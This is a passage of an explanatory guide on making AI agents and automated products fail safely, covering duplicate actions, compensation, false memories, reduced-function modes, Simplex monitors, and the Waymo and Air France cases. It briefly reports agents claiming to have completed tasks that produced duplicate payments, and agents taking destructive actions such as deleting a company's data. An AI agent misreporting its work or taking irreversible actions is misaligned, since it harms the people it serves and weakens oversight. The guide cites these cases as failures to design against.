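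Li proves that better reasoning can't remove the problem. A payment request may be lost for good or arrive two hours late, and until it arrives, the agent sees the same thing either way. An agent that always completes the payment within an hour must resend a lost request, so it will also resend the delayed one and pay twice. Waiting longer helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, which few do.

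Offering a key on every service reduced duplicates from 28% of trials to 4%, because agents used keys in 98% of the trials where they could. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off their first attempt or changed it when they retried. When software attached the keys instead, 99% of trials ended with every action carried out exactly once. These trials used simulated services and deliberate faults, so failure rates will be lower in real use, but the causes of failure apply to any service.

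If a service doesn't accept keys, the agent should stop and hand an uncertain action to a person. In the refill clinic, a search that finds no order at the pharmacy doesn't prove that none is coming, so a phone call is safer than a second order. Staff can't rely on the agent to report duplicates, because in 90% of the trials with a duplicate, it said it had completed the task. The clinic should therefore compare its log with the bank's or pharmacy's records every day.

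### Compensating actions

An idempotency key prevents a second payment, but a payment to the wrong supplier or a duplicate that has already gone through needs a compensating action.

The idea goes back to *Sagas* (1987), by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, which dealt with database transactions that take a long time. A saga divides a long transaction into shorter ones and pairs each with another that offsets it. If a later step fails, the system runs the offsetting steps in reverse order. Suppose the refill assistant orders medicine, charges the patient and then fails to book a courier:

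order → charge → courier booking fails → refund → cancel order

Undoing steps in reverse is safer because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the assistant cancelled the order first, it might lose the order number it needs for the refund.

Sagas suit work whose steps are known in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so there may be no compensating action prepared for what it just did. Wang and colleagues describe Planarian, a system that records a compensating action for each change an agent makes in other systems and runs those actions if the agent rolls back. This works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. A simple rule for the clinic would be to let the assistant use a tool without approval only if staff have already written and tested a way to offset the tool's effects.

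Compensation can fail too. The bank may be offline when the assistant tries to refund a charge, and a retry could refund it twice, so each refund needs its own key and log entry. Even a successful refund doesn't restore the earlier situation, because the patient may have paid an overdraft fee or gone without the money for a week. Li therefore counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

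The order of the original steps can also reduce the damage. If the assistant books the courier before it charges the patient, a failed booking needs no refund. In general, the step that is hardest to offset should come last.

### Effects that nobody can undo

Sah and colleagues classify effects as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. A team can classify the effects of every tool its agent uses in the same way, but an effect's class often changes over time. This table applies the classification to the refill assistant.

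| Effect | What staff can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong draft, not yet sent | Delete it | Nothing |
| Wrong order at the pharmacy | Cancel it, until the patient collects the medicine | A delay |
| Wrong charge | Refund it | Fees, and days without the money |
| Password sent to a stranger | Replace the password | Anything the stranger did before the change |
| Message read by the wrong patient | Send a correction and ask for deletion | The reader's knowledge of it |
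| Diagnosis disclosed | Tell the patient and try to limit the spread | The disclosure |
| Wrong dose taken | Arrange medical care | Any harm to the patient |

If an AI agent at a clinic leaks a password, staff can make it useless by replacing it, but they have no equivalent fix for a leaked diagnosis. Deleting the agent's copy helps in neither case, since someone else may have one. In one task that Zhuang and colleagues used, the agent has to erase leaked credentials from a project's history, but first it must list them so that staff can replace them. The clean-up also deletes old records that hold the only copy of some coworkers' unfinished work, so an agent that erases the credentials too soon permanently destroys that work.

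The best protection against irreversible effects is a delay before they happen, much like Railway's 48-hour wait before deleting data. Wang and colleagues describe Cordon, which holds an agent's outgoing actions in a queue and checks them together before releasing them. This joint check can reveal problems that no single action shows, such as the same letter addressed to 300 patients. The drawback is slower service. The clinic could hold routine messages for ten minutes, send urgent ones at once, and require a person's approval for anything that contains a diagnosis.

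### Removing a false memory

A false note in an agent's memory can cause errors for weeks, and rolling back the model doesn't remove it. The note can also remain after the conversation is restored to an earlier point if the agent stores its notes outside the conversation.

Little research has addressed rollback for AI agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents' memory and other stored state, and found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the stored state had gone wrong. The collection is incomplete, but the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback, so they probably didn't miss a large body of it. The 27 works cover both easy and hard cases. Some restore a stored fact, others offset part of a task, and a few deal with effects in outside services. Several newer systems,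 including AgentRewind, have appeared since.

In a hypothetical case at the refill clinic, with invented figures, the assistant reads a supplier's newsletter and stores a note that a blood-pressure medicine now comes in 10 mg tablets, but the newsletter was about a different brand. A pharmacist notices the error ten working days later, after 4,000 refills.

1. **Block the note.** Staff mark it as withdrawn so that the assistant can't use it. They don't delete it yet, because they need it to trace the damage.
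2. **Find its source.** The note's record points to the newsletter, and staff check everything else the assistant learned from it.
3. **Find its copies.** The assistant may have repeated the claim in a summary, a saved procedure, a search index or a message to another agent. Staff withdraw these as well and rebuild them from sources they have checked.
4. **Find the decisions based on it.** The log shows that the assistant had the note or one of its copies in front of it for 31 refills. Staff redraft the 9 that it hasn't ordered yet, cancel the 12 that patients haven't collected, and phone the other 10 patients.
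5. **Check that it has gone.** Staff ask the assistant about the tablets in several different ways, since Ding and colleagues cite evidence that supposedly forgotten information can resurface when the question changes.

The search is quick only if the assistant kept the right records from the start. It needs to record each note's source, date and links to anything derived from it, and which notes the model was given before each action. Without these records, staff would have to search all 4,000 refills. The search can still return decisions that the note didn't influence, because a model may ignore part of what it reads, but checking a few extra refills is better than missing a patient.

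Most memory systems don't track these links well. On MEME, a benchmark that Ding and colleagues describe, the systems tested scored only 3% on carrying a change through to dependent entries. The survey also cites a finding that a memory that keeps an outdated conclusion but loses its source is worse than no memory, because the agent stays confident and cannot correct itself.

Restoring the whole memory to its state before the newsletter would be simpler, but it would also erase ten days of correct notes, perhaps including a newly reported allergy. It makes sense only if the false note has spread too far to trace. If staff do restore it, they should save the newer notes separately and check each one before adding it back.

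If a patient asks the clinic to erase their data, some of it may remain in a log that nobody can alter. To avoid this, the clinic can keep the personal details in a separate store and put only a reference number in the log. After the clinic deletes the details, the log still shows that a note existed and which actions relied on it, but not what the note said about the patient.

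## Designing reduced-function modes

While staff trace a false note in the refill assistant's memory, the assistant can draft refills for clinicians to approve but shouldn't order anything on its own. This is a reduced-function mode, a planned way of running with fewer abilities or under narrower conditions. Most products need several of these modes because different faults disable different abilities.

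### A ladder of modes

A team can arrange the modes as a ladder, from full service at the top to a complete stop at the bottom. Each mode needs entry and exit conditions, a list of permitted functions, a time limit and a notice to users. This ladder for the refill assistant is a hypothetical example.

| Mode | Enter when | The assistant may | Longest stay | Notice | Move up when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
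| Full service | All checks pass | Draft refills and order the routine ones | No limit | None | – |
| Suggestions only | Clinicians reject 4 of 50 sampled drafts, or staff find a false note | Draft refills, but order nothing without approval | 2 days of overtime | On each draft: "The pharmacy won't get this until you approve it" | Staff have removed the cause, and auditors reject at most 14 of 400 drafts |
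| Fixed rules | Clinicians reject 10 of 50 drafts, or the model is unavailable | Repeat unchanged prescriptions, using ordinary software; send the rest to staff | 16 days | A list of the refills that staff must handle | The model, drafting unseen, passes the same audit |
| Human service | Patients' records are missing or unreliable | Show a saved queue with the medicine each patient has left | 1.6 to 8 days | A phone message tells patients how to request an urgent refill | Records pass a day of spot checks |
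| Stopped | Someone presses stop, or the queue is wrong | Nothing | 1.6 days | An alarm for staff, and the same phone message | A clinician has checked the assistant and restarts it in human service |

The middle rungs buy time. If staff do everything by hand, at 150 refills a day, the first patients run out after 1.6 days. Suppose the fixed rules can handle 240 of the 400 daily refills. Staff then face 160, so the backlog grows by only 10 a day. For patients who order with one day of medicine left:

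safe time = 1 × 160 ÷ (160 − 150) = 16 days

When a fault occurs, the product should switch directly to the most capable mode that doesn't depend on what failed. If patients' records are unavailable, for example, fixed rules are no safer than the model, because both require allergy information. As the product recovers, it should move up one mode at a time so that staff can check each restored function before adding the next.

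When the time limit on a reduced-function mode expires, the product should switch to a more limited mode. After two days of overtime, managers will want to restore automatic ordering, but the clinicians' fatigue doesn't show that the assistant works again. If the cause of the failure remains, the clinic should switch to fixed rules.

### Why returning takes more evidence

If a product enters and leaves a reduced-function mode at the same threshold, it can flip back and forth. For example, a chatbot that measures its share of failed answers every hour might reduce service above 5% and restore it below 5%. Flipping is less likely if the chatbot restores service only after three readings in a row below 3%.

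| Hour | Failed answers | Same threshold both ways | Stricter return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | Full | Full |
| 2 | 5.3% | Reduced | Reduced |
| 3 | 4.8% | Full | Reduced |
| 4 | 5.2% | Reduced | Reduced |
| 5 | 4.7% | Full | Reduced |
| 6 | 5.4% | Reduced | Reduced |
| 7 | 3.2% | Full | Reduced |
| 8 | 2.6% | Full | Reduced |
| 9 | 2.4% | Full | Reduced |
| 10 | 2.5% | Full | Full |

The first rule changes the mode six times and the second changes it twice. The second rule keeps the chatbot in reduced mode for eight hours instead of three, but with fewer switches, users can tell what to expect and unfinished work is less likely to get lost. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. A thermostat that turns heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C works the same way.

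The 50-draft check is so small that it usually misses a rise in rejections from 2% to 5%, so relying on it to restore ordering could easily bring back a faulty assistant. The ladder therefore requires an audit of 400 drafts. Because of approval fatigue, someone other than the approving clinicians should read them.

A reduced-function mode can also hide the problem that triggered it. Suppose a chatbot can give 100 full answers a minute but receives 120 requests a minute. It switches to short answers, which take half the computing, and its load falls from 120% to 60% of capacity. A rule that restores full answers whenever the load is below 90% would do so immediately and overload the chatbot again. The rule should instead estimate the load under full answers and restore them only when requests fall below, say, 80 a minute.

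### The Simplex architecture

For machines that move, engineers have a well-developed way to decide when to switch. Lui Sha, a computer scientist, described it in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In the summary by Crenshaw (2008), the Simplex architecture combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. For a robot, it works like this:

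1. A complex controller normally drives the robot. It performs well, but nobody can prove that it is always safe.
2. A simpler controller stands by. It might do nothing except brake in a straight line. Engineers prove that it can bring the robot to a safe stop from a defined set of starting conditions.
3. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the robot will still be within that set after the next command.
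4. If it won't be, the monitor gives control to the simple controller while the robot can still stop.
5. The complex controller gets control back only when the robot is well inside the set again.

Suppose the robot moves at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². Its brakes act 0.3 seconds after an obstacle comes too close.

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

= 2 × 0.3 + 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 metres

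The monitor must switch before the gap shrinks to 2.6 metres. A monitor that switched at 2 metres would detect the danger too late to keep the robot from hitting the obstacle. The delay has to include the time between checks, because a robot that passes one check at 2.7 metres away will be 2.5 metres away a tenth of a second later.

The limit depends heavily on the conditions. At 4 m/s, the robot needs 9.2 metres to stop. At the original speed, it needs 4.6 metres on a slippery floor that halves its braking. If the floor is dry but a person is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, they cover 2.3 metres before it stops, so the gap must be at least 4.9 metres. A proof that assumes a dry floor and a stationary obstacle doesn't cover a slippery floor or an approaching person.

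Sha also applied the idea to sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list first, and the system then checks whether the items are in order and all present. If not, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list instead. The result is correct however badly the fast program behaves, and the slow program sets a limit on how long the work can take.

A backup isn't enough by itself. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a presentation of Sha's paper, Foo says Sha showed that dividing a development budget among several different versions of a program can make a system more or less reliable, depending on how the versions fit together. A simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions matters more.

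### Learned controllers

A neural network is hard to verify, so it is a natural choice for the complex controller. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) reviews work on such designs, including the Neural Simplex Architecture, which pairs a neural network with a verified controller and a module that decides when to switch. The verified controller doesn't have to do everything the network does, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. For example, a delivery robot's backup controller only has to stop the robot safely, even if the parcel is then not delivered.

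The proof covers only some starting conditions, which engineers call the region of attraction. If they can certify only a small region, the monitor must intervene early and often, and the network's extra ability goes to waste. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by providing several verified controllers. While the robot is running, the system works out a region to suit the current conditions, and it can switch safely between these controllers. In tests with deliberate faults, it kept the robot safe, including when the complex controller was a network trained to imitate examples.

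Switching also depends on knowing where things are. Cruise's software had the wrong position for the pedestrian, so even a perfect stopping calculation would have used a false measurement. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the design to perception. It points out that several copies of a learned component give little protection against a design fault they all share, and that different algorithms or types of sensor are less likely to fail together.

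A series of safe moves can still end badly, as when a delivery robot avoids every obstacle but runs out of power in a fire exit. To avoid this kind of failure, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a framework that checks whether each high-level command leaves the rest of the trip possible, given the remaining checkpoints, forbidden areas and budget.

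### Why language tasks rarely fit

A robot usually approaches danger gradually, and its monitor can measure how close it is. One wrong word can make a chatbot's answer about medicine dangerous, and no sensor can measure how close an answer is to causing harm. Once a user has acted on the answer, a backup controller can no longer intervene.

Checking is also harder. It is much easier to check that a list is in order than to sort it, but checking medical advice takes nearly as much knowledge as giving it. The checker is often another model, which makes its own mistakes.

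*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that change cloud systems. Conventional monitors enforce formal limits on a machine's state, but an agent can propose a change that breaks no formal rule and is still a mistake. The command that deleted PocketOS's data, for example, was formally valid. The paper proposes a gate that a change must pass before it takes effect. Software can strictly enforce the gate's procedure, but the judgement about whether the change makes sense is still probabilistic.

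Using several checkers helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose a change needs approval from three models, each of which misses 10% of bad changes. All three will miss only 0.1% of bad changes if their errors are independent, but could miss nearly 10% if they tend to miss the same changes.

Teams can put firm limits on the parts of a language product that can be measured. Ordinary software can compare a proposed dose with the last prescription or block a payment above a set amount. Instead of conversing freely, a chatbot can offer answers that experts have approved word for word. The software might still choose the wrong answer, such as advice about a drug with a similar name, so it is safer to let the user choose from a short list of titles.

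### An insulin pump without glucose readings

Insulet's Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump that sticks to the skin and receives readings from a separate glucose sensor. In Automated Mode, its software calculates a dose every five minutes and aims for a glucose level that the user sets between 110 and 150 mg/dL, according to the US clearance documents republished by Innolitics.

The readings can stop because the user's body is blocking the signal, radio interference is disrupting it, or a new sensor is warming up. After 20 minutes without a reading, the app displays "Limited" and the pump enters a mode called Automated: Limited. According to Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025), the pump then compares two background rates every five minutes and delivers the lower one. One is the rate programmed for manual use, and the other is calculated by the software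 from the user's past insulin needs.

This choice is cautious because too much insulin can quickly make a person unconscious, while too little usually does harm more slowly. The mode keeps the essential function going but no longer responds to changes in glucose.

The user now has to do some of the device's work. They should move the pump and sensor into each other's line of sight, check the sensor, and use a finger-prick meter before deciding on a dose for a meal. They can also switch to Manual Mode, in which the pump follows its programmed rate without automatic adjustments. The software resumes its adjustments once readings return. This exit condition is easy to meet, but it is reasonable if the readings are sound, because readings were all the software lacked.

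The weak point is a sensor that keeps sending wrong readings. A falsely high reading can make the pump deliver too much insulin, which can cause a seizure or death. The 20-minute timer doesn't help because the readings haven't stopped. The pump raises an alarm if it has delivered the maximum amount of insulin, or none, for too long. Otherwise, the user has to notice that the reading doesn't match how they feel, test their blood and switch to Manual Mode.

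### Air France 447

The Omnipod changes mode without requiring an immediate response, but the crew of an Air France Airbus A330 had to respond immediately when their flight controls changed mode on June 1, 2009. They were flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night, and the captain had just left two copilots at the controls. The French investigators, quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the aircraft's speed probes. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law".

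In normal law, the computers prevent the pilots from raising the nose so far that the wings lose their lift (a stall). Alternate law removes that protection, so the copilots had to start flying by hand just as a mistake became much more dangerous.

One copilot raised the nose, and in less than a minute the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable speed readings, and neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

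The displays added to the confusion. When the controls changed to alternate law, the crossbars that show pilots where to point the aircraft disappeared. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reports that the bars then returned several times, and that the pilot may have followed them when they indicated more nose-up. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected it, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

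According to FlightGlobal, the investigators attributed the pilot's excessive movements to the shock of the disconnection. They also criticised the crew's training. The crew suffered a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation", in words quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *French probe of 2009 crash in Atlantic blames pilots poor training* (2012). Better displays alone might not have saved the flight, but the case gives several reasons to change modes carefully.

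A notice should state what the product has stopped doing and what the person must do now. "Alternate law" is accurate, but it means little to someone who rarely sees it. If the refill assistant loses the allergy records, "Allergies not checked: look them up before you approve" is a better notice than "Fixed rules unavailable." A failed aid should also stay off until someone confirms that it works, because intermittent guidance looks trustworthy each time it returns.

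Where possible, the product should stay in a safe state while the person catches up. The refill assistant can hold orders for an hour without harm. An aircraft with faulty speed readings can't wait, so its crew need to practise the change beforehand.

### Narrowing the conditions: Waymo's 2026 recalls

A product can also keep all its functions but operate in fewer places. Waymo did this in 2026 after its robotaxis drove into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes. The restrictions worked as temporary fixes only if Waymo could recognise the conditions it meant to avoid.

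On April 20, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected the water, slowed down and drove in. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* reports that the water swept it into a creek. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at more of the times and places where they might meet a flooded higher-speed road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that Waymo did this with weather-related controls and map changes, and that it was still developing a final remedy. All 3,791 recalled vehicles had the restriction on the first day.

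A month later, another empty car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta. The April restrictions failed because they relied partly on official weather alerts, and the street flooded before the National Weather Service issued one. The recall report describes the restrictions as limits on where and when the cars drove, although The Next Web calls them a failed software patch. After the Atlanta incident, Waymo suspended service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had been suspended since April.

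Waymo later used broader restrictions. It suspended its Bay Area service during flooding on November 18, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported. Five days later it stopped the service again, before a storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) cites forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides. Closing a whole region in advance cancels many trips that would have been safe, but the company doesn't have to know which streets will flood.

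Closed freeway lanes were a different problem. Every car's map shows where the freeways are, so Waymo could reliably exclude them, but its decision to return to them was a mistake.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11–19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter construction zones; Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| Before May 18 | Waymo lifts the restrictions after improving how cars detect and respond to closures |
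| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 16 | It begins installing new software |
| June 25 | It begins to resume freeway service |
| October 1–November 9 | Cars enter closed lanes in 11 more incidents |
| November 11 | California bars the cars from its freeways; Waymo soon stops using freeways nationwide |

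NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covered 3,871 vehicles, describes the events up to June. It attributes the defect to cars failing to recognise construction zones or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Rivers (2026) describes the later incidents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, which reports a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these later incidents. It was still working on a remedy when it filed the new recall in November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

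California has now set its own condition for lifting the freeway ban. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the state wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The state has given no date for a decision. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can gather evidence in the conditions its service has to avoid.

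Road tests alone would take a long time. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about one every 3.6 days. By the rule of three, the whole fleet would have to drive for about 11 days without an incident before Waymo could be 95% confident of any improvement. If the test cars covered a fiftieth of the fleet's usual freeway distance, they would need about 18 months. Even 18 months could be too short, because the incidents came in clusters. Waymo can get evidence much faster by replaying the recorded incidents and building mock construction zones on a closed course, as long as it varies the layouts enough that it doesn't train the cars for one arrangement of cones.

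Restricting a product to narrower operating conditions can also move the risk elsewhere. A car that avoids freeways spends more time on city streets, among pedestrians and cyclists. The team should check whether the product is safe enough in the remaining conditions, particularly if many more trips will now take place there.

### Falling back to another model

A chatbot that falls back to an older or smaller model can keep answering nearly every kind of question, but that model has no proof of safety, unlike a robot's simple fallback controller. An older model may lack a recent defence against attacks, and a smaller one may follow its standing instructions less reliably. Models from the same company may also share the fault that made the fallback necessary.

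So the fallback needs its own tests, with the prompt, tools and filters it will actually use. A good overall score for the main model says nothing about the substitute. Suppose a smaller model would get 24 of the clinic's 400 daily refills wrong, which is 6%. The team sorts the errors and finds this:

| Type of refill | Number a day | Wrong drafts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same medicine and dose, no new information | 250 | 2.5 | 1% |
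| Anything else | 150 | 21.5 | 14% |

Staff can handle the 150 harder refills by hand, so the clinic could give the smaller model only the simple ones. That would remove about nine-tenths of the model's errors without creating a backlog. Ordinary software should sort the requests, because a model that makes more mistakes may also be worse at recognising a difficult case. If clinicians also check the simple drafts, they will have less time for the harder refills, so the team has to include that work in its calculation.

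Switching models in the middle of a task creates further risks. The new model may have a shorter context limit than the old one, and if the software silently cuts the beginning of the conversation, the mention of the patient's allergy may be lost. The new model may also carry forward a mistake that the old model made earlier. It is safer to start the new model from the patient's current record and the log of completed actions, and to leave out the old model's conclusions.

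A substitute model may make different mistakes, so users need to know about the switch if it affects what they should check. A warning such as "Check kidney function: this version often misses it" would help them, but a small label with the model's name won't help most of them.

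## Working through outages and lost connections

A substitute model helps only if the product can reach it. Most AI products rely on outside services, any of which can fail while every part of the release bundle is working. Robotaxis are the clearest example, because a car that loses contact with its company can block traffic.

### Listing the dependencies

The team first lists everything outside the product that the product needs to work. For each item, the team records what would stop if it were unavailable and what the product could keep on hand to continue working for a while. Here is part of a list for the invented refill assistant.

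| Dependency | What stops without it | What the clinic keeps on hand |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model, on a provider's servers | Drafting | Fixed rules for unchanged prescriptions |
| Patients' records | Drafting and checking | A copy from the night before |
| The pharmacy's ordering service | Ordering | A queue of unsent orders, and a phone number |
| The login service | Everything, including the fallbacks | Emergency accounts that work without it |
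| Power and internet | All of the above | A battery, a mobile connection and a printed queue |

Teams easily forget the login service, but its failure locks staff out of the tools they need to handle the outage. Blocking each outside connection in a test copy of the product is a good way to find the ones nobody listed.

The team should also work through the list in reverse, starting with each possible cause and identifying everything it would disable at once. When part of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, the outage affected both the traffic lights and some of Waymo's own facilities. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks. A plan for dark traffic lights would have been of limited use that evening if it relied on those facilities and networks.

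### What has to run locally

Anything the product needs to reach a safe state has to run on the device, because the product must be able to reach that state without a connection. Anything that must happen faster than a message can travel also has to run there. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American support centres and 250 to those abroad. A question to a centre abroad and its answer therefore take at least half a second, not counting the time a person needs to think. A car at 108 km/h covers 15 metres in that half second.

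Robotaxi companies therefore leave steering and braking to the car and use remote staff for advice, such as a path around an obstacle. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, wrote in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo and Zoox gave similar assurances about lost connections. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey), a report on the companies' replies, objects that this assumes a car can get off the road without advice. The objection matters most when the car has requested help because it can't interpret the road ahead.

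A chatbot has much less to keep locally, but it can at least save what the user has typed, show a notice that the service is down, and display any emergency phone number without contacting a server.

### Noticing a lost connection

A connection usually breaks without any alert, so a car that receives nothing from its company can't tell whether the link is dead or the company has nothing to send. To tell the difference, each side sends the other a short signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals and treats the link as lost when several in a row fail to arrive.

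Allowing more missed signals before declaring a connection lost reduces false alarms but slows detection. Suppose 1,000 cars each expect a signal every second, and 1% of signals go missing at random. If a car declares the connection lost after three missing signals in a row, the chance of a false alarm at any given second is one in a million. The fleet expects 86 million signals a day, so it would have about 86 false alarms a day. With a limit of five, it would have about one every four months. The longer limit delays detection by two seconds, which is acceptable if the car can drive safely on its own in the meantime.

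Real losses come in bunches, for example in tunnels, so false alarms would be more common than this. The team should set the limit from recorded gaps in the signal, and can use different limits for different responses. A car might stop accepting new passengers after ten seconds of silence and look for a place to park after two minutes.

Requests to an AI model need a timeout, but a single limit on the whole answer works badly because a long answer may take a minute even when nothing is wrong. Many services send the answer word by word, so the product can set one limit for the first word and another for the gap between words. If the model normally starts answering within five seconds, a five-second limit on the first word would detect an outage quickly without cutting off long answers from a working service.

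Timeouts also have to be compatible across layers of the software. If the refill assistant abandons a draft after 30 seconds, but the software underneath it makes three 20-second attempts, the third attempt is wasted because it starts after the draft has been abandoned.

### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

The blackout began with a fire at a substation and cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it should go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company set up these checks as a precaution in its early days. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests eventually came in faster than staff could answer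 them.

The two fullest accounts, both filed with California's utilities regulator, are Waymo's (2026) and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Waymo detects some dark signals, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
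| About 3 PM | Waymo's facilities have lost power, and it starts to call cars back |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends rides |
| 6–8 PM | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |
| Next day | Rides resume, except where the power is still out |

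Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, which numbered at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. The 1,593 stops include cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so dividing that number by the 7,000 crossings wouldn't give a failure rate.

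The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, and the mayor eventually contacted the company directly. SFMTA found 42 separate incidents in the city's records, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes staff left many others unrecorded because they were busy with the emergency, and it can't always separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout.

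Suspending rides didn't clear the streets, since the cars still had to park or return to their depots through the same dark intersections. At a March 2026 hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said it had not suspended rides immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The utility's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. A company should decide in advance how long a queue it will tolerate, and act on that limit rather than on a forecast.

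Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, called the event a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their wireless connections, rejected the advice they received, blocked one another so that staff had to free them in a particular order, or been delayed by a backlog of requests. Waymo's account confirms only the backlog. Smith also argues that a car shouldn't count as highly automated if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

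Where the connection still worked, a heartbeat wouldn't have detected this problem, because the signals would have kept arriving while nobody answered the car's questions. The car therefore needs a second timer that starts when it asks for help and triggers its own safe response if nobody answers in time. At an intersection, that might mean crossing when other drivers have clearly given way, or turning right and parking.

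### Why the queue grew so long

A shortage of staff can stop most of a fleet. In an invented example, each of 1,000 cars drives for an average of 15 minutes before it needs help, then waits for one of 25 staff, who each spend two minutes on a request.

requests staff can clear = 25 × 60 ÷ 2 = 750 an hour

If every car kept moving, the fleet would make 4,000 requests an hour. The queue grows until so many cars are standing in it that the others make only 750 requests an hour:

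cars driving = 750 × 15 ÷ 60 ≈ 190

Staff are helping another 25, and the remaining 790 or so are waiting.

average wait = 790 ÷ 750 ≈ 1.05 hours, or 63 minutes

If the requests start suddenly and come at random intervals, just over half the fleet stops within 15 minutes. Waymo suspended rides about 55 minutes after its surge in requests began, and has since added an alert for sudden surges.

Hiring enough staff for the worst day is expensive, since this fleet would need about 118 people, nearly five times as many as it has. Letting the cars resolve more cases without staff has a larger effect, but only once they can resolve most of them.

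| Questions the cars settle themselves | Cars driving | Cars stopped | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 810 | 63 minutes |
| Half | 375 | 625 | 48 minutes |
| 80% | 940 | 60 | 3 minutes |
| 90% | 985 | 15 | Almost none |
| 90%, but the rest take staff 5 minutes each | 750 | 250 | 45 minutes |

When cars settle half the questions themselves, the wait shortens by only a quarter, because cars that don't have to wait drive on and soon ask about something else. Counting requests alone can also mislead, as the last row shows. The questions that cars can settle are likely to be the easy ones, so each of the others may take longer.

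Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there attribute dark traffic lights to the outage and request confirmation less often. With fewer confirmations, a car will sometimes go when it should have waited. This tradeoff is reasonable in a blackout, when dark signals are expected and a stopped car may be blocking an ambulance. Waymo still has to make sure that the notice reaches cars that have lost their mobile connection. A car could also infer a blackout after encountering several dark signals in a row.

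Taking cars off the road helps too. In the example, 25 staff can support only about 210 cars without a growing queue. A fleet of that size would carry almost as many passengers as the full 1,000, with hardly any cars stopped in the street. According to Zoox's letter to Markey, the company makes fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are too busy.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. With 25 people each taking two minutes per request, somebody becomes free about every five seconds. If they answer the most urgent requests first, a car in front of a fire engine gets help almost at once, even when the average wait is an hour. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a system to prioritize requests. Emergency services should also have a separate phone line with its own staff, so they don't wait behind requests from cars.

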